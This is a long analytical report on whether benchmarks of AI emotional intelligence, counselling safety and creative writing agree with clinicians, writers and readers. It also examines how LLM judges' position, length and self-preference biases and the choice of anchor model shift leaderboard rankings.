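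The professionals in CounselBench agreed much more closely, perhaps because they compared short answers to the same question, and some of those answers were plainly poor. Long conversations give experts more to disagree about. If psychologists differ this much, a service should care which approach to therapy its model follows, and it can't choose that approach from an overall score.

The psychologists' comments also explain why clinicians and clients might rank models differently. One wrote that the AI "kept patients in their comfort zone", which encouraged them to avoid difficult feelings. Another model offered four options to a patient with severe depression and little energy, who might have struggled to choose one. A client could easily find the first conversation kind and the second helpful.

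MindEval left out emergencies such as imminent self-harm. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on high-risk conversations, including ones about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. It tested 33 models, many with several prompts and settings, on the same 200 simulated patients. Six clinicians rated 151 conversations. The LLM judge, GPT-4o, matched their consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. The higher figure doesn't show that the judge is better than a clinician, because a consensus removes some of the individual errors that lower agreement between two people.

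Nearly all the models did well on supportive conversation. They differed most in exploring risk, which means asking questions to find out how much danger someone is in. Scores for this ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. In the opening example, a supportive reply would tell the woman that her grief makes sense, and a reply that also explored risk would ask how much she drinks, whether she is safe and who could be with her tonight.

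The overall ranking and the ranking on risk had a Spearman's rho of 0.81, so models that ranked high overall usually ranked high on handling risk too. But GPT-5.5 ranked first overall, while Claude Fable 5 ranked first on risk. One version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranked 41st on risk but 91st of 125 entries overall, so a service that shortlisted models by overall score would have missed it.

### How this compares with EQ-Bench

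No published study appears to have ranked the same models by both clinicians' ratings and EQ-Bench 3 or 4, so nobody knows how well the two rankings agree. The counselling studies can't answer this indirectly, either. Professionals rated only three models in the main part of CounselBench, and psychologists rated only three in MindEval. With three models, a random ranking would match the clinicians' order exactly one time in six. MindEval and K-Bench have longer rankings, but those come from LLM judges that clinicians checked.

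Comparing scores from different versions of a model doesn't establish whether EQ-Bench and AttuneBench agree. xAI reported high EQ-Bench ratings for Grok 4.1, while Grok 4 came last in AttuneBench. These results don't necessarily conflict, because xAI could have changed the model's emotional style between the two versions.

EQ-Bench's criteria give some reason to doubt that it would reproduce a clinical ranking. None of the eight that determine its rating specifically covers whether the model explored risk. K-Bench results suggest that strong models are now hard to separate on supportive conversation, at least with a clinical checklist. Pairwise comparisons can still separate them, but a slightly warmer reply may not matter much to a clinician who wants to know whether the model asked about suicide.

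Researchers could test this directly by choosing ten models with similar EQ-Bench ratings and using CounselBench's method, with 100 questions and five professionals rating each answer. That would require 5,000 ratings. The professionals in CounselBench took a median of 82 minutes to rate 20 answers, so the work would take roughly 340 hours at that pace, and probably more because some took much longer. The test would also need longer conversations, since a clinician can't tell from one reply whether a model would have gone on to ask about the drinking.

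## Whether creative-writing scores match writers' and readers' judgement

Surge AI has used Hemingway-bench to compare the judge on EQ-Bench's creative writing board with professional writers. In this contest, screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copyeditors and other experienced writers made more than 5,000 blind pairwise comparisons. They scored both answers in each pair for overall quality, then rated them on eight specific qualities, including creativity, coherence, humour and truthfulness. Some prompts were typical requests, such as a bedtime story, a complex business document or an email to a landlord. Others were deliberately hard, such as a piece in the style of 1950s Beat poetry.

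The writers' ranking has been fairly stable. Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* lists 35 models, led by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Twelve of them also appear in an earlier list on Surge AI's *Leaderboards*, and only two of the 66 pairs among these twelve have changed order. The later ratings probably include the earlier votes, though, so this is weaker evidence of reliability than a second panel of writers would provide.

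Surge AI is paid to supply raters, design blind comparisons and produce evaluations that, in its words, "a lab can stand behind publicly". It therefore gains if AI developers believe that AI models judge prose badly.

### The 43% figure

According to Surge AI, EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with the company's expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". "As little as" implies that this is the lowest of several results, but the company doesn't give the others. It also doesn't say which prompts the figure covers, how many comparisons it made or how it treated ties. If the judge and the writers must always choose one of two stories, random guessing would agree with the writers 50% of the time, so 43% looks worse than chance. If a tie counted as a third possible answer, the chance level could be as low as 33%.

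How to interpret the 43% figure depends on the sample size. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval would run from about 33% to 53%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. With 1,000, it would run from about 40% to 46%, which would mean the judge tends to pick the stories that writers liked less.

Reporting the lowest result also exaggerates the problem, just as publishing the best of several Arena scores inflates a rating. If the judge agreed with writers 55% of the time and was tested on ten groups of 50 comparisons, the worst group would show about 44% agreement on average. The published figure could therefore come from a judge that is slightly better than chance overall, which would still be poor.

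Surge AI also says that many leading AI developers have found EQ-Bench scores to be "often negatively correlated with good creative writing". It doesn't name the developers or give any data, so the claim is weak evidence.

### A story overloaded with metaphor

One of Surge AI's examples is easier to assess because anyone can read both stories. The prompt asked for a short story in the style of the American novelist Rita Mae Brown about moving from high school to college. Kimi K2 Instruct, a Chinese model then ranked second on EQ-Bench's creative writing board, wrote one story, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the other.

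Several writers compared a story by Kimi with one by Gemini, and all of them preferred Gemini's plainer story, in which a roommate's cat called Houdini keeps escaping. Kimi's narrator compares time to a hound circling a tree, "nose to bark, tail to the past", and her mother wears a housecoat with roses "faded to the color of old guilt". One writer counted four metaphors in the first five sentences and called the effect "excessive to the point of parody". The same writer complained that the story runs on for years after college, until the narrator has a law degree, two novels and an ex-wife.

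EQ-Bench's judge strongly preferred Kimi's:

| Criterion | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic characters and insight | Kimi | +++++ |
| Interesting and original | Kimi | ++++ |
| Writing quality | Kimi | ++++ |
| Coherence | Kimi | +++ |
| Following the instructions | Kimi | ++++ |
| World and atmosphere | Kimi | ++++ |
| Avoiding clichés | Kimi | ++++ |
| Avoiding verbosity | Gemini | + |
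| Avoiding poetic overload | Gemini | ++ |

The judge gave Kimi 28 plus signs and Gemini three. It favoured Gemini on Paech's two criteria against showy prose, so it seems to have detected the overwriting, but it then seems to have rewarded the same metaphors under originality, writing quality and atmosphere. Even if Gemini had received the maximum of five plus signs on each of the two showy-prose criteria, Kimi would have won by 28 to 10.

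EQ-Bench's 4,000-character limit may explain the judge's high mark for following the instructions. Kimi's story jumps to "Years later" after roughly 4,200 characters, so if Surge AI kept the limit, the judge wasn't given the ending that the writer objected to. The limit can't explain why the judge didn't penalise the metaphors, because they begin in the second sentence.

A company criticising a rival method can choose its examples, so this one doesn't show how often the judge goes wrong. The difference in Kimi's overall rank is harder to dismiss. Kimi once held second place on EQ-Bench, whereas Surge AI's writers put Kimi K2 Instruct 33rd of 35 models. Many of the models now above it on the writers' list are newer, but Gemini 3 Flash, which was already available when Kimi held second place, scored 168 points higher. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means writers would prefer Gemini's answer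 about 72% of the time. *kimi k2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Kimi had also taken first place on Lech Mazur's short-story ranking, where the judges are also language models.

### Judges trained on readers' votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on a much larger set of human preferences, taken from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. Judges had to pick the story with more upvotes in each of 2,480 pairs.

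To make the pairs fairer, the researchers required both stories to have at least 10 upvotes and the more popular one to have appeared later, so that its lead didn't come just from being visible for longer. The longer story was originally the more popular one in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length gave no advantage.

| Judge | Agreement with Reddit readers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the task | 78% |
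| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the untrained judges, and Surge AI says EQ-Bench's judge is based on it. Claude's 73% is far above 43%, but the task was probably easier because people wrote the stories and the two in each pair differed clearly in popularity. Fein and colleagues also tried several instructions for each family of judges and kept the most accurate. Some of these instructions asked directly which story would get more upvotes, whereas EQ-Bench asks its judge about literary qualities.

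Training on 43,827 older pairs raised the small Llama model from 58% to 78%, but an upvote can reflect a good joke, lucky timing or the author's reputation. To test whether the trained judge had learned something more general, the researchers used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to generate 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The judge picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 people recruited online compared them. They preferred the story the judge rated best only 56.4% of the time. If the judge's scores closely matched these readers' tastes, they should have preferred it much more often.

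The trained judge did even worse on preferences from professional writers. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) built a set of tests from such preferences, mostly about AI-written text, in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* Fein and colleagues tried their judge on five tests from the set, and it scored between 47% and 50% on three of them.

Training a judge on experts' preferences made it better at predicting them. The judge that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained this way reached 74% on their combined benchmark, where leading language models barely beat chance. When it chose among several revisions of a text, nine experienced writers preferred its choice 66% of the time. Paech could probably improve EQ-Bench with a trained judge, but he would first have to decide whose taste it should learn, such as that of Reddit users or novelists.

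### What role-play fans voted on

*RP-Bench* is a small community project that ranks 20 models on role-play, a kind of interactive fiction in which the model plays a character. It uses 2,013 votes from 338 people and scores from LLM judges. Spearman's rho between the voters' order and the judges' scores ranged from −0.31 to −0.07, depending on the scoring method.

The evidence is too thin to conclude that LLM judges prefer what people dislike. Only 11 of the 20 models have a rating from the main set of votes, and with 11 models, rho would have to be beyond roughly ±0.62 to make chance an unlikely explanation. The voters also barely separated the models, whose ratings range from 1472 to 1534, with 95% intervals about 260 points wide. When the human ranking is this uncertain, even a very good judge could fail to match it.

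Another mismatch is that voters in the main contest compared single replies, while the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scored whole conversations. *RP-Bench* later ran a second contest in which 116 people cast 434 votes after reading complete 12-turn dialogues. Across all 20 models, the correlation (rho) between these voters' ranking and Claude's scores was 0.50.

The change also appears among the 11 models in both contests, so different line-ups don't explain it. For these models, rho with Claude's scores is −0.14 for the votes on single replies and about 0.60 for the votes on whole dialogues. Rho between the two human rankings is −0.13. The margins of error are wide, but the simplest reading is that a reply can be entertaining on its own without being part of a good conversation. The votes on whole dialogues are therefore more relevant to a game studio that wants characters to stay interesting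 for an hour.

### How far people agree about good writing

Disagreement among readers limits how often any judge can agree with them. If every pair of stories splits readers three to one, two readers picked at random will agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A judge that always chose the majority's favourite would agree with a randomly picked reader 75% of the time, which is the highest rate possible.

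Disagreement among experts suggests a limit on how closely any score can match their judgement. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects many measurements of this disagreement, including a study in which experts passed or failed short stories on separate aspects of craft. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.27 for coherence, 0.39 for structure, 0.44 for voice and 0.66 for theme. If half the stories passed, a kappa of 0.27 means that two experts agreed about 64% of the time, so the best possible judge would match one expert on coherence about 76% of the time. Joke writers also agreed only moderately about what was funny, at 0.40 on a similar scale. By comparison, people who check factual claims reached a kappa of 0.68.

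A ranking can still be more reliable than the individual comparisons behind it, because voters' personal quirks tend to cancel out over thousands of votes. A judge's mistakes can cancel out too, unless they consistently favour one model's style, which is the worry in the Rita Mae Brown example.

Agreement between scorers also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. For *RAVEL* (2026), researchers hired 36 people with degrees, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, to score AI-written texts. Pairs of scorers reached a kappa of 0.71. Each prompt had nine texts, and if some were plainly weak, the scorers would have easily agreed about those.

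In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a small Korean study, three readers marked essays by students and four AI models. All three gave every model a higher average than the students, with gaps from 9 to 31 points. But they disagreed about the order of the models, with two putting Qwen2 first and one putting GPT-4o first. They agreed least about creativity and natural phrasing. Some of this is luck, since there were only six essays from each source, but a buyer comparing the top few models on a leaderboard also faces the difficulty that readers may disagree about which is best.

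Experts and ordinary readers can also disagree as groups. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 trained writers, nearly all from creative writing degree programmes, to imitate passages by 50 acclaimed authors. Three language models followed the same instructions. Three of the trained writers and five college-educated members of the public then judged each pair without knowing which passage was the AI's. The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases, while the public preferred the AI's.

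The two groups also gave different reasons. Members of the public praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. The experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and how imagery and syntax served the meaning. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon trained GPT-4o further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's passage 62% of the time, so their earlier preference for human writing wasn't a blanket rejection of machine writing.

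No single judge could have matched both the experts and the public on the original passages. The essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* criticises researchers for treating such disagreement as noise and training models towards whatever is most popular. The results from Chakrabarty and Dhillon support this criticism, because random noise wouldn't split the two groups so consistently. Which group is the better guide depends on the purpose. A literary magazine should probably follow the experts, but a publisher of holiday thrillers has good reason to care what the public finds easy to read.

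### Speeches, adverts and business documents

Writing at work usually has a narrower purpose than fiction, and prose that might pass in a story can spoil a work document or speech. For one prompt in Surge AI's contest, models wrote a short speech thanking school staff for gift cards they had sent while the speaker's child was in hospital. Kimi K2 Instruct wrote that the cards "stopped being plastic and became oxygen". The writer who judged the speech thought such lines might suit an awards ceremony but were awkward for someone dropping off coffee, and preferred a simpler speech by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Chat.

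Another prompt was for a text message from a woman leaving her partner. Amazon's Nova 2 Pro wrote one with headings such as "Reasons Why" and "What's Next", and included a promise that he would have plenty of time with the children, although she was leaving them with him. Surge AI's writer chose GPT-5.2 Chat's plain paragraphs, but EQ-Bench's judge preferred Nova's message, praising its "clear organization" and giving it four plus signs for world and atmosphere. The test is slightly unfair because Paech designed those criteria for stories, but the result is a good reason not to use a fiction ranking to choose a model for emails.

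Some models' strengths also depended on the type of writing. According to Surge AI, the version of GPT-5.2 that software developers use was "excellent at professional tasks like emails and marketing copy" but struggled with more creative ones. Kimi K2's business writing was competent, while its fiction strained for effect with phrases like "prognosticative pastry". Hemingway-bench combines all types of writing into one ranking, and these descriptions don't show how many places each model would move if the types were ranked separately. That version of GPT-5.2 ranks 30th of 35 on the later list, so a marketing department that relied on the overall ranking would have rejected a model whose marketing copy the writers admired.

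*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) ranks models separately by advertising task. The researchers asked 16 models for insights of under ten words, campaign ideas of under fifty, and deliberately unconventional "wild ideas" for 100 brands. They then collected 11,012 comparisons of the models from 678 people in advertising and marketing. All three researchers work at Springboards.ai, which makes AI tools for advertising.

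They also gave three LLM judges instructions adapted from EQ-Bench's creative writing test. Spearman's rho between the judges' rankings and the professionals' ranged from 0.14 to 0.63, depending on the judge and the type of brief. The highest correlation was for wild ideas, perhaps because they most resemble the fiction those instructions were meant for.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first for wild ideas and second for campaign ideas, but was comparatively weak on insights, where GPT-4o was among the leaders. DeepSeek Chat was near the top on all three. Bhat and colleagues warn that these separate rankings may be unstable, and the vote counts and win rates support this. If the votes were evenly spread, each model had about 460 for each type of brief, which gives its win rate a margin of error of nearly five points. Most win rates were between 45% and 55%. Even in the overall ranking, the professionals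 would prefer top-ranked DeepSeek Chat to the much older, bottom-ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo only about 61% of the time.

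## How the choice of judge changes the ranking

The three LLM judges in the advertising study all used instructions adapted from EQ-Bench, but some of their rankings were much closer to the professionals' than others. On any leaderboard with an LLM judge, the ranking depends partly on the choice of judge. It also depends on the judging criteria, the order in which the judge reads the answers, whether it scores answers or picks a winner, which opponents each model faces, and the method for combining the verdicts.

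### Equally accurate judges, different winners

Designers usually justify a judge by how often it agrees with people, but two judges with the same agreement rate can rank different models first. Suppose models A, B and C each write a story for the same 100 prompts, and experts compare the stories in pairs. Two LLM judges then compare the same pairs, and each judge disagrees with the experts on 20 of the 100 prompts for every pair of models.

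The first judge's mistakes cancel out because, for each pair of models, ten favour one model and ten favour the other. The second judge also makes 20 mistakes per pair, but in pairs that include C, all 20 favour C, perhaps because C writes the longest stories.

| Comparison | Experts | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55–45 | 55–45 | 55–45 |
| A against C | 60–40 | 60–40 | 40–60 |
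| B against C | 60–40 | 60–40 | 40–60 |
| Total wins | A 115, B 105, C 80 | A 115, B 105, C 80 | C 120, A 95, B 85 |

Both judges are 80% accurate, but the second puts the experts' last choice first.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described three judge biases that could consistently help one model. A judge may favour an answer because of its position, because of its length, or because the judge wrote it. The paper had too little data to determine whether judges favour their own answers, but later studies have measured all three effects.

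### The judge's instructions

The judge's instructions define what counts as better. EQ-Bench's nine criteria for stories include world and atmosphere, which is why its judge could praise the atmosphere of a break-up text. With different criteria, the judge could pick a different winner from the same two texts.

In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, the Collective Intelligence Project observes that a judge's marks for an essay also shift subtly depending on how someone poses the question. There is little evidence on how far this would move models on a leaderboard.

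Many designers also ask the judge to reason in writing before it gives a verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that this had mixed effects on position bias. When judges compared two answers, leaving out the written reasoning reduced the most extreme changes of verdict caused by swapping their order. An intermediate step before the final ranking helped when judges ranked a longer list.

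### The order of the answers

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the first or second answer regardless of content. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 LLM judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a software development benchmark, and collected more than 150,000 judgements. The judges compared each pair of answers in both orders. The table shows how often five of the judges gave the same verdict both times.

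| Judge | MT-Bench | DevBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 23% |

Chance doesn't explain these reversals. When Shi and colleagues repeated a comparison with the answers in the same order, the most capable judges gave the same verdict at least 95% of the time. The direction of the bias also varied by task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer on DevBench, so a designer can't measure the bias on one test and use it to correct the results of another.

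Judges changed their verdicts most often when the two answers were close in quality. This is a problem for a leaderboard because buyers most want to tell apart the best models, which tend to give answers of similar quality.

These judges are now old, but some newer ones have the same problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 25.3% of answer pairs when the order changed, and a small Qwen 3 model on 44.4%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance.

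Emotional questions seem especially hard to judge consistently. *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) had 20 models give advice on 100 personal dilemmas and then judge one another's replies. When the order of two replies was swapped, the average judge kept its verdict only 49.2% of the time. Claude 3 Opus was the most consistent, at 74.6%. GPT-4o favoured whichever reply came first in 47.5% of pairs.

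If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, the effect on a ranking depends on the order of the answers. Suppose a judge picks the first answer automatically in 30% of comparisons, and in the rest it prefers model A to model B 60% of the time. If A always comes first, it wins 72% of the comparisons and leads by about 164 rating points. If A always comes second, it wins 42% and trails by about 56 points. If each model comes first equally often, A wins 57% and leads by about 49 points, whereas it would lead by about 70 with a judge that didn't have the bias.

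Swapping the order of the two responses, as EQ-Bench's creative writing test does, stops position from helping one model more than another. But the 30% of comparisons that the judge decided by position still don't show which response is better, so the gaps between models come out smaller than they should.

Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability score of any judge in the study, 0.992, but also one of the worst position biases, 0.192. It also had the third-lowest agreement with the correct verdicts on a separate test. Because a judge can make the same mistake every time, Paech's claim that EQ-Bench uses a "consistent judge" doesn't establish that the judge's verdicts are correct.

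### Longer answers

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits an answer's quality into two parts to explain why judges favour long answers. "Desirability" covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as being correct, consistent and polite. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

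They tested the first part by changing the desirability of GPT-4's answers while keeping the information roughly constant. An answer pasted three times, which was longer but added no information, lost to the original more often than it won. Toxic, illogical and rambling answers also lost. They tested the second part by asking for more or less detail. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. The judge, also GPT-4, was therefore responding mainly to the extra information, not to the word count.

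Hu and colleagues wrote a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. With this prompt, GPT-4 beat its own ordinary answers 70.16% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 150 rating points. The prompt also raised Llama 3 70B's win rate against GPT-4's ordinary answers from 34.3% to 56.5%.

A judge's preference for more informative answers may not always be a bias. A patient who asks about a drug's side effects may be glad of a fuller answer, but someone who has just lost a parent probably won't want every aspect of grief covered thoroughly. A leaderboard that averages over both cases can't show when the preference is appropriate.

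There are two common remedies for a judge's bias towards long answers. Hu and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length, so that a model gains nothing by writing more. EQ-Bench truncates long answers, as Zhao and colleagues did at 250 words, but this only limits the advantage of long answers and does not help short ones. In their ranking, Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose replies averaged 115 words, came last of the 20 models, although its Arena rating at the time was the second highest in the group. The older Gemini 1.0 Pro averaged 228 words and came fourth. The longer replies may have been better, but the ranking would have been of little use to a buyer who wanted brief ones.

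### Judges that prefer their own answers

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified preference from bias by using mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks whose answers a program can check. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, with each pair shown in both orders.

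Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and they were usually right to do so. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, the largest Qwen 2.5 model was correct in 96.57% of the cases where it chose its own answer. But when only the other model's answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, only the judge is right on 95 and its rival does better on the other five. The judge chooses itself every time on the 95 and 86% of the time on the five. About 96% of its choices in its own favour are then correct, yet the rival gets credit for fewer than one of its five problems. This matters when choosing a specialised model, because a model that is weaker overall but better at one task may get little credit for that task.

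Chen, Wei and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful kind of self-preference. Since reasoning had mixed effects on position bias, a designer who changes the instructions to fix one bias should also check the others.

Stories and supportive replies have no answer key, so researchers need another way to decide when two answers are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the answers of 20 models to 100 prompts. They treated two answers as equal if their average marks out of ten were within a quarter of a point of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own whichever answer came first. As a baseline, they counted how often it chose a preselected answer when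 both answers came from other models.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

The sizes are less certain than they look, because two other AI models, GPT-5 and Gemini, judged which answers were equal. If LongCat's answers have a merit that those models miss, LongCat may be right to choose them. Three human experts judged a deliberately difficult selection of answers, and they agreed with the automatic method about which ones were equal 79.8% of the time. That is good enough to trust the broad pattern, in which some judges strongly favour their own answers and others do the opposite.

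A Claude judge isn't necessarily hard on Claude models, because the direction of the bias can differ between models in the same family. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet scored itself about 11 points out of 100 higher than the whole panel did, while Claude 3 Opus scored itself 8 points lower. EQ-Bench's judges have been Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Yang and colleagues didn't test. Estimating the bias on a board requires testing the particular judge it uses.

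Yang and colleagues made the most biased judges choose a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, which reduced their self-preference by 31.5% on average. EQ-Bench's pairwise comparisons use a similar method, but one quality can still influence the judgement of the others, as happened in its verdict on Kimi's metaphor-filled story.

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) measured self-preference by having ten models judge themselves and one another. The models' scores for themselves differed from the other judges' average by −21% to +56% on the paper's own prompts, and by −38% to +90% on ArenaHard. These percentages are relative, so they sound larger than the differences in win rate. GLM-4-Flash, at +90%, gave itself a win rate of 34%, while the others gave it 18%. GPT-4o, at −38%, gave itself 26%, while the others gave it 42%. If only that one score changed, either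 model would move one place among the ten.

Judges' disagreement about other models' answers may matter more. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each model's rating varied from judge to judge. On ArenaHard, the standard deviation was about 100 points for GLM-4-Plus but 342 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The choice of judge therefore affects some models' rankings much more than others'.

### Marks or direct comparisons

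An unbiased judge's scores can also produce two different rankings, one by average score and one by head-to-head wins. Suppose the judge gives model A's three stories 9, 9 and 9 out of ten, and model B's stories for the same prompts 10, 10 and 6. A has the higher average, 9 against 8.7, but B wins two of the three comparisons. A counselling service that fears one terrible reply should prefer the ranking by average score, while a novelist who will generate several drafts and keep the best might prefer the ranking by wins.

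*FairJudge* (2026) cites evidence that a judge can also contradict itself, marking one answer higher and then choosing the other in a direct comparison. Comparisons aren't always more accurate than separate marks. Zhang and colleagues cite results from RewardBench, a test for judges, on which GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time when comparing answers and 88.0% when marking them separately. Smaller models, however, tended to do better with separate marks.

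In April 2026, Lech Mazur's short-story ranking switched from averaging marks from 0 to 10 to having LLM judges compare two stories at a time. Both stories must include the same ten elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a tone, so neither model gets an easier task. As on EQ-Bench, comparing stories in pairs should separate good models better, but it doesn't measure them against an absolute standard.

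### The comparison model

Comparing every model with every other soon becomes expensive. With 22 models and 750 prompts, this requires 173,250 comparisons. Many benchmarks, including ArenaHard and AlpacaEval, reduce the cost by comparing every model with a single one, called the anchor.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor on the second version of ArenaHard. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau between the resulting ranking and Arena's ranged from 0.324 with OpenAI's o3 as the anchor to 0.581 with Qwen3 32B, which means that between 66% and 79% of pairs of models were in the same order as on Arena. Another table in the paper gives a narrower but still large range for the same judge, 0.371 to 0.562.

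The choice of anchor affected agreement with Arena at least as much as the choice of judge. When five judges each compared all the pairs without an anchor, their tau with Arena ranged from 0.333 to 0.514, a difference of 0.181. For a single judge, switching the anchor changed tau by between 0.181 and 0.305.

A very strong or very weak anchor (the model that all the others are compared with) makes many comparisons uninformative. The strongest model, o3, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When two models both lose to o3 on a prompt, the result doesn't show which of them is better. A middling anchor beats some models and loses to others, so it separates them more often. With o3 as the anchor, 45% of the results distinguished between a pair of models, compared with 61% for the weaker o3 Mini.

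This explanation fits the judge's own full ranking better than it fits Arena's. Qwen3 235B was the third-worst anchor for reproducing the ranking DeepSeek-V3 produced by comparing every pair of models, but the second-best for matching Arena. Avoiding extreme anchors is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee agreement with people.

The choice of anchor may also raise the rank of related models. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen1.5-32B as the anchor, and the larger Qwen1.5-110B finished first, ahead of GPT-4o, which led Arena at the time. They suggest that a model may have an unfair advantage over a smaller version of itself. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by rerunning the whole ranking with another anchor.

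EQ-Bench's creative writing board avoids most of these problems by pairing each model with others of similar strength. A greater concern is that its comparisons all come from the same 32 prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that if a judge prefers one model in 55% of the comparisons that separate the two, a test needs 617 such comparisons to detect the difference reliably.

### Adding up the verdicts

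The designer of a benchmark also decides how much each of the judge's verdicts counts. Zhao and colleagues counted a strong preference as three wins and treated a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. EQ-Bench gives more credit for a larger margin. Both weightings help a model that wins some comparisons by a lot over one that wins more of them narrowly.

Mazur's two published ratings show how much the calculation can affect a ranking. His main rating uses the margins of victory and puts GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting first, GPT-5.4 at medium second and Claude Opus 4.7 third. In the Bradley–Terry ratings, which he keeps for reference, first place stays the same, but second and third swap and Baidu's ERNIE 5 falls from 17th to joint last of 23.

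### Several judges, or a trained one

Combining judges should help if their biases differ. In the example with models A, B and C, three judges could each be 80% accurate, with one favouring A, one B and one C. The first gives A 75 wins out of 100 against B, the second gives A 35 and the third 55. The average is 55, which matches the experts' result, and the averages for the other two pairs also match exactly. But if all three judges favour C because it writes long answers, the average is as wrong as each of them, and the extra votes make the wrong order look more certain.

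Zhao and colleagues tested a real panel by asking 102 people to compare replies from nine of their 20 models. Spearman's rho between the people's ranking and the full panel's was 0.92. A panel of the smallest model from each company reached 0.88, as did a panel of four models that ranked high on Arena. These smaller panels did almost as well as the full one, because with nine models the difference between 0.92 and 0.88 is equivalent to two extra swaps of neighbouring models. A single judge, DBRX Instruct, reached 0.917.

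The full panel's main advantage was that it separated the models more clearly. Its confidence intervals didn't overlap for 90.5% of pairs of models, compared with 53.3% for the average single judge. Part of this difference probably comes from counting 20 verdicts on each pair of replies as if they were independent. When the panel cast a single majority vote on each pair of replies, the figure was 73.7%. In simulations, adding more than about nine judges brought little further benefit.

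The human ranking is itself uncertain, because two people agreed on which reply was better only 51.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Averaging many votes can still produce a meaningful order, but a difference of 0.04 in rho shouldn't be given much weight. Zhao and colleagues also found that their panel matched people better than the first EQ-Bench did, but the panel judged the same kind of dilemmas that the people saw, while EQ-Bench set a different task.

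Letting each model judge itself hardly affected the panel's ranking, since one biased vote in 20 carries little weight. EQ-Bench 4's three judges offer less protection against this bias, because a single judge provides a third of the verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the consensus of all ten, rather than just averaging the ratings. This necessarily made the judges agree more, but it also raised their average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81 on 100 new prompts. The researchers warn that the method could reinforce a bias that most of the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

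Another option is to train the judge. *FairJudge* trains one on pairs of answers with superficial differences that it should ignore, and rewards it for giving the same result whether it scores answers separately or compares them. This could remove some contradictions, but a consistent judge can still have the wrong taste. The LitBench judge's weak results on professional writers' preferences suggest that training can also tie a judge to one group's taste.

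## How prompt wording and decoding settings change the ranking

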